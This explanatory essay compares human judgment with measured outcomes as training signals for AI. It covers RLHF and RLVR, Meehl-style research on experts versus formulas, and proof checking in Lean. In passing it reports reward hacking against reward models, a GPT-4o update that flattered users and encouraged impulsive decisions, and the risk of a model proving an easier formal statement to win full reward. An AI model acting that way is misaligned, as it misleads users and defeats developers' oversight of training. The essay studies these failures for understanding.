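# When human judgment should override measured outcomes in AI training

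## Human judgments and measured outcomes as training signals

Developers use two kinds of feedback to train AI systems and decide whether to release them. One is human judgment, in which people read, use or compare a system's outputs and give their opinion of them. The other is the measured outcome, a result that can be recorded without asking anyone's opinion of quality, such as a passed test, a checked proof or a repaid loan. The two often agree, but when they don't, someone has to choose between them. An override is a decision in which a person's judgment replaces the result of a measure or a rule.

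Psychologists have compared expert judgment with statistical formulas since the 1950s, when Paul Meehl reported that the formulas usually predicted at least as well as the experts. How far that result applies to AI training depends on what people do when they judge AI systems.

### How a reward shapes a model

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers then show it examples of good answers, and after that they usually apply reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring process gives each one a rating, called the reward, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. If the reward leaves out something the developers care about,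 this stage of training doesn't directly encourage it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes indirectly from people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, starts from a real comparison. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. An evaluator preferred the second answer. Developers collect large numbers of these choices, known as evaluator preferences, partly because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

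Next the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It assigns each response a score r. The usual assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, is that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A high score therefore means that people would probably prefer the response to the alternatives, not that it is good in an absolute sense.

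In the last step, developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly on the reward model, which can score far more responses than people could read. They normally subtract a penalty from the score when the language model moves too far from the model they started with. The reward model only estimates what people like, so heavy training against it can produce responses that score well but that people dislike, which is one form of reward hacking.

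Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does without the raters and the reward model. Developers choose tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a task, the program returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the update proceeds as before. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write the two objectives side by side, and they look almost the same: a verification function sits where the reward model used to be. (In RLVR the model also usually writes out its reasoning before it answers.)

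Developers like training on programmatic checks for practical reasons. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on this stage of training, lists low cost and perfect repeatability, and adds that a checking program is hard to game as long as passing the check means achieving the goal. It recommends making a task verifiable if at all possible. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason for choosing RLVR over RLHF. Every training prompt had an unambiguous programmatic check, so the developers did not need a reward model whose errors might overwhelm the training signal.

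Measured outcomes also have drawbacks. On hard tasks a model may almost never succeed, and a long run of zero rewards gives it little to learn from. A check also covers only a small part of quality. Liu and colleagues point out that helpfulness, safety, tone and style mostly fall outside it, so they treat RLVR as a complement to RLHF.

### One patch, scored both ways

Suppose a user reports that a program crashes whenever it opens an empty file, and a model writes a patch (a small code change) to fix it. Under RLVR, a script applies the patch and runs the project's tests. If they all pass, the reward is 1, regardless of how the patch works.

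Under RLHF, a reviewer compares this patch with another and picks the better one. The reviewer might prefer the other patch because this one copies forty lines that already exist elsewhere in the project. Training the reward model on that choice and thousands of others leads it to score duplicated code somewhat lower.

Either signal can be wrong. The tests may not include a file that contains a single blank line, so a patch that fails on such files still gets a full score. The reviewer may read quickly and miss an error that any test run would have exposed.

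METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows, in practice, a proxy gap, a difference between what someone measures and what someone wants. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who or what had written each one. Most of the patches had already passed the automated tests of a well-known coding benchmark. They would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The AI agents came from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so the figure does not establish what AI is capable of.

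### Three kinds of human signal

"Human feedback" covers signals that have little in common beyond coming from a person. The easiest to collect is a user's reaction, typically a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. It takes a second and comes from someone who really wanted an answer. OpenAI finds it useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but also reports that it can favour agreeable responses.

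A paid rater's comparison is slower and more deliberate. The rater compares pairs of responses under written instructions, and what the choices mean depends heavily on those instructions. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts two early projects. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a 2022 model, "to our preferences". They answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and they counted it against applicants for the rating job if they agreed with the researchers' own labels less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Both projects recorded a long list of choices between A and B, but the choices stand for what the researchers would have preferred in OpenAI's data and what the raters themselves thought in Anthropic's.

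Experts can also make holistic judgments, weighing everything in their heads and reaching an overall view without a formula. The maintainers in METR's study did this, as do the OpenAI staff who spend time with each new model before launch and ask whether it behaves as the company intends. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". Experts can consider things that nobody thought to measure, but their judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and other people may find them hard to inspect.

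### Where judgment and measurement conflict

Developers often want a model to be both correct and pleasant to deal with, so they first have to combine measured outcomes and human judgments in the reward. According to *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026), they rarely go beyond a weighted sum. The weights then determine which signal prevails when the two conflict, sometimes without anyone having intended it. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and the reward model's preference score, between 0 and 1, counts double. A curt correct answer with a preference score of 0.3 gets 1.6 points, and a charming wrong one with a score of 0.9 gets 1.8.

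An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later said that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Human judgment and measured outcomes can also conflict when developers test a finished model. Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, based on an automatic screening followed by five experienced engineers' examination of each suspicious task. Some tests required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions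 failed. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI sided with the reviewers and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

Finally, human judgments and measured outcomes can conflict when a company decides whether to release a model. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its automated evaluations looked good and a trial with a small group of users went well, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched the update, then began to roll it back within days and later said the launch was the wrong call. The trial results also included human opinions, because the trial counted thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences as well as tracking usage patterns. OpenAI was therefore largely weighing the combined quick reactions of many users against the considered judgments of a few testers.

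Some companies specify who has the final say. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes a process in which staff collect test results, expert assessments and outside reviews on catastrophic risks, and a named official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decides what they imply. Judgment can also lead a company to be more cautious than its rules require. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company withheld the model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, though the formal scaling policy did not require this. The same document includes a section of staff members' impressions of the model, on the grounds that formal evaluations often miss subtler parts of a model's character.

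### Predicting an outcome and deciding what the outcome should be

When the reviewer reading the patch says "This will crash on Windows", that is a prediction, and anyone can check it by running the program on Windows. "This is too convoluted for our project" could be a prediction or a standard. If the reviewer means that convoluted code will slow the team down next year, it is a prediction that takes longer to check. If the reviewer means that the project should not accept code like this, the remark sets a standard, and no later event could refute it the way a clean run on Windows would refute the claim about the crash.

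When people have agreed on which outcome matters and a judge estimates how it will turn out, the judgment is a prediction. They can test the judge's accuracy by recording the predictions, counting the errors and comparing the judge with a formula that had the same information. A judgment about what should count as a good outcome is a verdict on the target. No measurement can settle it, because choosing a measurement requires the same sort of decision.

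Coyne draws a closely related distinction between three reasons for a developer to listen to raters. Raters may extend the developer's own views to cases the developer has no time for. They may supply evidence, such as whether a medication dose is correct. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how a system should behave. Each role calls for different checks. When raters extend the developer's views, the developer can check their labels against its own. When they have authority, discarding those who disagree with the developer defeats the purpose of consulting them, and disagreement among them doesn't indicate error.

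This distinction differs from the one between facts and values. Whether most people in a community would find a song lyric offensive is a question about values, but a rater who answers it is making a prediction that a survey could check. Checks on raters are also limited. InstructGPT's researchers could test their raters' labels against their own, but they had no other labels against which to test their own preferences.

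In their book *Noise*, as summarised by getAbstract, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein draw a similar distinction between predictive and evaluative judgments. But they note that predictions about the distant future, or about what would happen under conditions that may never arise, are often nearly impossible to score in practice. They also note that even where no right answer exists, an observer can still measure noise, the unwanted variation between judgments of the same thing. For example, a maintainer who accepts a patch on Monday and rejects an identical one on Thursday is being inconsistent, whatever the proper standard is.

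The research that began with Meehl compared how accurately experts and formulas predicted the same recorded outcome. Disputes over the objectives of AI systems often involve both prediction and the choice of target, meaning what the system should aim for. The person who preferred the Ramaphosa answer may have chosen it because it was right or because they liked the advice to check a recent source, and the recorded choice does not show which. Coyne gives the example of asking a chatbot who won the 2020 US election. The question has a factual answer, but whether the chatbot should give it or decline to take a stance is a decision about the target. Evidence that formulas predict better than experts bears on the factual part of such disputes but does not settle who should choose the target.

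People who work on AI training hold three broad positions on whether human judgments or measured outcomes should prevail. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want rewards to come from the measured consequences of a system's actions wherever possible, rather than from experts' opinions of those actions. The training method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose in *MONA* represents the opposite view, that human judgment should be able to overrule the measure. It replaces the observed result with an overseer's estimate of whether an action is wise. Others would keep people's ratings but use a fixed rule to reach the overall verdict. Judges score the criteria in a written list, called a rubric, one at a time, and the rule combines the scores. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric-based rewards of this kind that use AI judges.

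## What seventy years of comparing experts with formulas found

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess that seems to be the earliest test of experts against a formula. To predict which prisoners would succeed on parole, Burgess used the records of 3,000 men, 1,000 from each of three prisons. (Some later accounts, beginning with Meehl's, mistakenly give 1,000 men in all.) He chose 21 factors that experts considered relevant, such as age, offence and whether the man had ever held a job. Burgess gave each man a point for every factor in his favour and added up the points.

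*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists had also sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. Predictions that a man was unlikely to violate parole were right 85% of the time for one psychiatrist, 80% for a second and 86% for Burgess's tally with a cutoff of ten points. Predictions that a man was likely to violate parole were right 30%, 51% and 51% of the time, respectively. The tally roughly matched the better psychiatrist on each task.

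Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the outcome a little differently, with the psychiatrists slightly better than the tally at predicting success and far worse at predicting failure. They add that the psychiatrists left a sizable fraction of the men undecided, while the tally produced a prediction for everyone. Being able to skip hard cases should have made the psychiatrists look more accurate on the rest.

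### Meehl's review and its conditions

Paul Meehl was drawn to psychology by Freud's ideas and then studied at Minnesota under strongly anti-Freudian behaviourists. His 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, grew out of lectures on a dispute between psychologists who treated every patient as unique and those who looked for general laws. By then researchers had run about 20 comparisons of experts with formulas. According to Grove and Meehl, the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them. (Meehl originally scored one study for the experts, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

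In one of these studies, which Sarbin published in 1943, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. The formula used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both, along with further aptitude tests, personality and interest inventories, an interviewer's notes, and an eight-page form covering topics such as hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They then interviewed each student themselves. The counsellors did about as well as the formula for women and significantly worse for men.

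Wittman's 1941 study compared a 30-item scale with the judgment of psychiatric staff in predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were rather speculative clinical impressions, such as whether a patient's character was more "anal" or more "oral". The weights came from Wittman's reading of earlier research and were not fitted to these patients. Even so, the scale placed about 81% of the 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome categories, compared with about 45% for the staff. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's forecasts influenced the later assessment of how patients had done, which would have made those forecasts look more accurate than they were.

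Wittman's scale shows why Meehl separated the kind of information from the method of combining it. A rule is mechanical if the same inputs always produce the same prediction, however subjective those inputs are. A psychiatrist's opinion can be one of 30 items in the formula.

Meehl's conclusion also depends on some conditions:

- The expert and the formula work from the same information, or the expert has more.
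- The question has a short list of possible answers. A parolee violates parole or doesn't. For open-ended questions, Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable.
- Everyone accepts the criterion, meaning the outcome that determines whether a prediction was right.
- The comparison uses average accuracy over many cases, so one brilliant call counts once.

Recht adds that the information must be machine-readable. This was a severe limit in 1986, when Meehl noted that computers could barely recognise printed characters. Language models can now process a patient's whole record.

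### How often formulas win, and by how much

Researchers kept comparing experts with formulas after 1954, and William Grove and colleagues later pooled the results of these studies in a meta-analysis. Grove and Meehl previewed the findings in a 1996 article, and the full analysis came out in 2000. It covered 617 comparisons from 136 studies, on subjects including medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violations and business bankruptcy.

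Grove and colleagues excluded studies in which the experts and the formula had judged different people, as well as comparisons in which only the experts could decline to make a prediction. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the remaining studies and never had less.

Grove and colleagues summarised each study by the median difference between formula and expert. They called a study decisive if that median reached 0.1 on a common scale, equivalent, for example, to a formula being right 60% of the time and an expert 50%. The formula did better in 64 studies and the experts in eight, while another 64 were roughly ties. If neither method had been better, the 72 decisive studies should have split about evenly. Grove had hoped to find areas in which experts did better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to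 the experts' additional information.

Summaries of these results give slightly different percentages. Of the 136 studies, 64 favoured formulas (47%) and eight favoured experts (5.9%). Recht reports 46% for formulas, 48% for ties and less than 6% for experts. Those figures would fit counts of 63, 65 and eight, so one study may have changed category between the 1996 preview and the 2000 publication. Meehl's 1996 preface to his book, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives the experts' share as "not more than 5 percent", apparently a loose rounding.

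Recht also puts the threshold for a decisive result at five percentage points, whereas Grove and Meehl's own example is a gap of ten. Their scale gives more weight to gaps near 0% and 100%, so a five-point gap would be decisive between 94% and 99% but not between 50% and 55%.

How people count the ties makes a much larger difference. If ties count as draws, formulas win in about half the studies. Grove and Meehl think it is fair to count ties as wins for the formula because it usually costs less to use, which gives formulas the win in 94% of studies.

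Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published another meta-analysis in 2006, covering 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners. In their most stringent sample of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than practitioners. According to Recht, 52% of those comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% were close and 10% favoured the practitioners. The share favouring experts was therefore somewhat higher than in Grove's meta-analysis.

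Grove and Meehl found that experience and professional training made little or no difference to how well experts did against formulas. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project: Effects of Experience on Judgment Accuracy* pooled 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that experience improved accuracy by a small but reliable amount, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

Hiring and admissions are especially useful for judging the size of the advantage, because *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies and broke the advantage down by criterion. The numbers below are validity coefficients, which are correlations between the predictions and what later happened. Zero means the predictions were useless and 1 means they were perfect.

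| Criterion | Samples | Formula | Formula, strictest correction | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

A formula fitted to one group of applicants partly fits chance patterns in that group, so it does worse on the next. The formula therefore has two columns, each correcting for this drop in a different way. The stricter correction estimates how well a formula would do if an employer fitted it once and then applied it to new applicants. The milder correction suits an employer who keeps refining the weights as more data comes in.

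For job performance, Kuncel and colleagues describe the gain from 0.28 to 0.44 as an improvement of more than 50%. With the strictest correction, the gain is 43%, which is still large. But the same correction eliminates the advantage for advancement and for academic achievement other than grades. Some samples are also small, such as the 188 people behind the training figures.

Before any correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, in which the correlation was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula. The experts in these studies generally knew the jobs and organisations well, and many had information about the applicants that the formula lacked.

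Expert judgment still has some value. A correlation of 0.28 is well above zero, and *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015), which pooled 39 studies of assessors who combined the evidence in their heads, found their recommendations useful. A formula can also beat an expert and still be inaccurate. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) reviewed 11 modern successors to Burgess's tally. Given one randomly chosen person who reoffended and another who did not, the tools gave the reoffender the higher risk score 57% to 75% of the time in the larger independent studies, compared with 50% by chance. Studies co-written by a tool's developers tended to overestimate its performance.

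Research on sexual offending includes an intermediate method called structured professional judgment, in which an assessor works through a set list of factors before reaching an overall opinion. *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism* cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies and more than 45,000 offenders, in which statistical tools predicted reoffending substantially better than unstructured judgment, and structured professional judgment was in between.

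### Why average scoring favours a rule

Recht argues that these results are unsurprising because they follow almost entirely from how Meehl set up the comparison. The argument uses standard decision theory that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

Take parole again. Each person i has some recorded data x_i, such as the answers on a form, and an outcome y_i, which is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 otherwise. A forecaster makes a prediction p_i. A loss function S(p, y) turns each prediction and outcome into a penalty, with lower numbers being better. The forecaster's result is the average penalty over all N people:

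average loss = (1/N) × Σ S(p_i, y_i)

Recht then adds a restriction. The forecaster has only the data to go on, so two people with identical data must receive the same prediction. That makes it possible to sort people into groups with identical data. Suppose that group x contains n_x people, that a share q_x of them reoffend, and that the forecaster predicts p_x for all of them. The penalty is S(p_x, 1) for those who reoffend and S(p_x, 0) for the rest, so the average loss becomes a weighted sum over the groups:

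average loss = Σ (n_x/N) × [q_x S(p_x, 1) + (1 − q_x) S(p_x, 0)]

Each group's prediction appears only in that group's bracket, so the forecaster can minimise each bracket separately. Besides the prediction and the loss function, the bracket contains only q_x, the rate at which the group's members reoffend. That rate is therefore the only fact about the group that affects the best prediction.

A common loss function is the Brier score, S(p, y) = (p − y)². If someone predicts a 20% chance of reoffending and the person reoffends, the penalty is 0.8², or 0.64. If the person doesn't, it is 0.2², or 0.04. With this loss, a little algebra turns the bracket into:

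(p_x − q_x)² + q_x(1 − q_x)

The forecaster can do nothing about q_x(1 − q_x), which reflects how unpredictable the group is. The squared difference disappears if the prediction equals the group's rate. Here is an invented example with 100 parolees:

| Group | People | Reoffended | Rate | Loss when predicting the rate | Judge's prediction | Judge's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
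| Medium risk | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| High risk | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Everyone | 100 | 28 | 0.28 | 0.168 | | 0.180 |

The judge ranks the groups correctly and gets the medium-risk group exactly right, but still scores worse overall than the rates. No other set of predictions, one per group, could score below 0.168.

A real rule has to estimate these rates from past cases, so it works only if future cases resemble past ones. But even if its estimate were off by 0.10 in every group, its average loss would rise by only 0.01, to 0.178, and it would still narrowly beat this judge.

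A different loss function can change the best prediction. If the forecaster must answer yes or no and all mistakes count equally, the best answer is yes only for the high-risk group, where more than half reoffend. If missing a reoffender counts four times as much as a false alarm, the best answer is yes for any group with a reoffending rate above 20%, which includes the medium-risk group. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that once people have chosen how to score decisions, the scoring determines which decisions are best.

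Few studies have compared doctors with diagnostic prediction rules, and those that have seldom found the rules superior. Differences in their results probably came mostly from how readily each called a patient ill, so which was better depended on how much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm.

### Was the contest rigged?

Recht concludes that statistical rules win "almost by definition", and that the comparisons are rigged because their designers made the problem mechanical before asking whether a machine could solve it. This is largely right when the expert has exactly the same data as the rule. The expert can then at best match predictions based on the true rates, and any inconsistency between similar cases makes the expert's score worse.

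But the derivation doesn't explain all of the studies' findings. It concerns the best possible rule, worked out in hindsight, and many of the rules in the studies weren't chosen that way. Burgess added up yes-or-no answers with equal weights, Wittman chose weights by judgment, and no theorem guarantees that formulas like these will predict as well as a psychiatrist.

The derivation also assumes that the expert knows nothing beyond the data in the formula, but most of the experts in Grove's studies knew more. Suppose a parole officer interviews the 40 people in the medium-risk group, then predicts a 10% chance of reoffending for 20 of them and a 50% chance for the other 20. If these predictions are accurate, and two people in the low half and ten in the high half reoffend, the officer's average loss is 0.17, well below the 0.21 that is the best anyone could get without the interviews. If the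 officer learned nothing useful from the interviews, and six people in each half reoffend, the loss is 0.25. The algebra allows either result, so only a study can determine which happens in practice.

In the studies, extra information rarely put experts ahead. It may still have helped them, since Grove and Meehl think that it probably explains some of the 64 ties. The puzzle is why it didn't help more. Their answer is that experts give the facts poor weights and also apply those weights inconsistently, which can cost more accuracy than the additional facts contribute. Kuncel and colleagues cite research that points the same way: after accounting for what a simple weighted formula captures, experts' judgments contain little or no further predictive information. That is a finding about people, and it could have turned out otherwise. (It also leaves open whether experts can spot a rare, decisive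 fact, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular filmgoer at home.)

The charge of rigging also concerns averages. Recht says that a person affected by a decision cares more about what happens to them than about the average. The psychologist Gordon Allport made a stronger version of this complaint in 1942. He wrote that a delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of such delinquents do. In Allport's view, each delinquent either will or won't reoffend, for reasons found in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill had a good reply to such arguments, which was that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is no guide either.

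Grove and Meehl answer with a thought experiment to show that rates matter even to someone who faces a decision only once. A dictator makes a prisoner play Russian roulette once and offers a choice of two six-chamber revolvers, one with five bullets and the other with one. There is no average over repeated games to care about, but any prisoner who wants to live will choose the revolver with one bullet.

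Meehl applied the same reasoning to experts who insist that a particular case is different. He would check how often they had been right when they said so before. If they had done worse than the formula on those occasions, he thought people should ignore them.

These replies work when everyone agrees on what to predict. Recht also worries that automating decisions would remove the discretion that doctors and judges often use to consider benefits the scoring leaves out. Better predictions wouldn't resolve that objection, because it is about what the score should include.

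### When people disagree about the criterion

Meehl's evidence is strongest for repeated predictions, mostly about people, whose outcomes are eventually recorded. It is weaker where conditions change quickly. Recht notes that statistical rules can lose accuracy within a few years as populations change, and that hospitals may keep using the same risk scores for decades. Kuncel and colleagues, however, say they know of no evidence that rules lose accuracy this way in hiring, where the main components of job performance have stayed fairly stable. Grove and Meehl add that experts also learned from past cases, often somewhere else, so their mental formulas can go out of date too. AI developers have less reason than employers to expect stability, because each new model may make different mistakes from the last.

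These studies often tested predictions against somebody's opinion. Kuncel and colleagues measured job performance by supervisors' ratings. In Wittman's study, staff met to decide how well each patient had responded to treatment. In these cases, the formulas predicted other people's later opinions better than the experts did.

The research mostly compares two ways of making a prediction, expert judgment and formulas, and either can be used to predict a measured outcome or a human rating. A reward model in RLHF is a mechanical rule that predicts evaluator preferences. Meehl's findings give some reason to expect that such a model could predict a panel's verdict better than an expert could, but they are not a reason to replace that verdict with a test result as the training target.

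How far experts trail a formula also depends on what they are predicting. In Kuncel and colleagues' data, the gap is 0.16 for job performance and 0.01 for academic achievement other than grades. A university that cares mainly about whether students finish their degrees therefore has less to gain from a formula than one that cares about grades, although the smaller gap is based on little data.

Suppose a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite. Grove and Meehl use this example to show that the school can't "use both", since it must either admit the applicant or not. If both are predicting grades, the evidence favours the formula. But the committee might accept that the applicant will get good grades and still prefer someone who plans to work in a town without a dentist. Its record at predicting grades is then irrelevant,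 because it is using a different criterion.

Burgess wanted a more liberal parole system and thought prediction scores would help bring it about. Recht quotes modern critics who object that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem does nothing to find better interventions, so a more accurate tool wouldn't satisfy them.

To compare the maintainers in METR's study with the automated tests by Meehl's method, a project would first have to choose a criterion that everyone involved accepts, such as the number of bugs users report over the following year. A maintainer who objects to ugly code might reasonably reject that criterion.

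## The case for training on measured outcomes

Meehl compared two ways of predicting results that were recorded later. A developer who can wait for the result may not need a prediction, because the result can supply the reward. Silver and Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems should learn mostly this way.

### Ratings given before the result

Silver and Sutton call the usual alternative to measured outcomes "human prejudgement". An expert reads a piece of health advice or a proposed experiment and decides how good it is before anyone has tried it. They think this usually limits how well the system can perform. If the system comes up with a strategy better than any the expert knows, but the expert doesn't see its merit, the expert will rate it poorly and training will make the system less likely to try it again. Asking more experts won't help if they all share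 the same misconception.

A grounded reward is a signal that comes from the environment after the system acts. For a health assistant, it could combine the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep. For a language tutor, it could be the student's exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too. If someone bakes a cake from the system's recipe and reports that it was tasty, the report is grounded because it describes a consequence of the recipe. Even an expert pastry chef's opinion of the recipe is prejudgement if the chef has only read it.

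People giving feedback can therefore be reporting an outcome or predicting one. A user who gives a joke a thumbs-up is reporting an outcome, since the joke was supposed to amuse them. A user who gives investment advice a thumbs-up a minute after reading it is reporting that they liked it and guessing that it will make money. Silver and Sutton include "likes" among many possible grounded signals, alongside profit, energy consumption and exam results, but a grounded signal can still be far from what the user wants.

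They also offer a historical argument. A system that learned physics from expert answers 1,000 years ago might have reasoned in theistic terms, and 300 years ago in Newtonian ones. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. (They also had to decide what to test and how to read the results, so the history supports checking judgments more than it supports doing without them.)

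### Moves that experts misjudged

The best-known evidence for a ceiling comes from the board game Go. Google DeepMind first trained its program AlphaGo on thousands of expert games, then had it play against versions of itself. In self-play, AlphaGo learned from who won each game, and nobody rated its moves.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Move 37 of the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, according to a retrospective by Google DeepMind (2026), the stone was in exactly the right position to win the game. If those commentators had supplied the reward, training would have discouraged the move.

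One move in one game is weak evidence, since a player can win despite a mistake. A later version of the program, AlphaGo Zero, is better evidence. It learned without any human games and became stronger than its predecessors, which had started from expert play. Silver and Sutton add that its successor, AlphaZero, discovered strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. These programs learned from so many games that a move's average results could show whether it was good.

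Go is an unusually easy case because its rules define exactly what winning means. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems of this kind never moved beyond such closed problems to open-ended ones, where many rewards are possible and most seem vague.

### Proof checking as a measure

Mathematics is closer to the work people want from language models, and it has a measure almost as exact as the result of a game. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language called Lean, in enough detail for a program to check every step against the basic rules of logic. Formal proofs like this used to be very slow to write. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

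A proof checker can also provide the training signal. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a checker. According to Silver and Sutton, it was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

A result from November 2026 shows how far a checker can go beyond what people can judge. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that apart from some trivial ones, all the zeros of a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers have real part ½. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Anthropic's model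 Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. It followed four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- The formal statement has to say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge used the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had already vetted.
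- The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof file.
- The code has to prove that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools confirmed that it did.
- The proof has to be valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the library. One checker took 3 minutes 15 seconds and another took 27 minutes 42 seconds, according to *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元. *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), from the German outlet KIberblick, pointed out that nobody had yet understood the proof when the communities certified it. A panel of raters would have had little basis for judgment except how plausible the claim seemed, and plausibility can mislead AI judges too. Anthropic reported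 in August that Claude was at first sceptical of one of its own findings about the same function.

People still had to decide what the checker should check. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that added the formal statement to Mathlib, well before the proof existed. Mistakes at this stage are easy to make. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No valid proof of that statement exists, so a checker would at least reject every attempt. A true statement that is easier than the intended one is more dangerous, because a model could prove it and collect the full reward. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard found about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not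 said that it did.)

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) looked for this kind of gap in another of Claude's proofs. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces, so a formal statement about Banach spaces would have missed the open question. The audit confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces, as intended.

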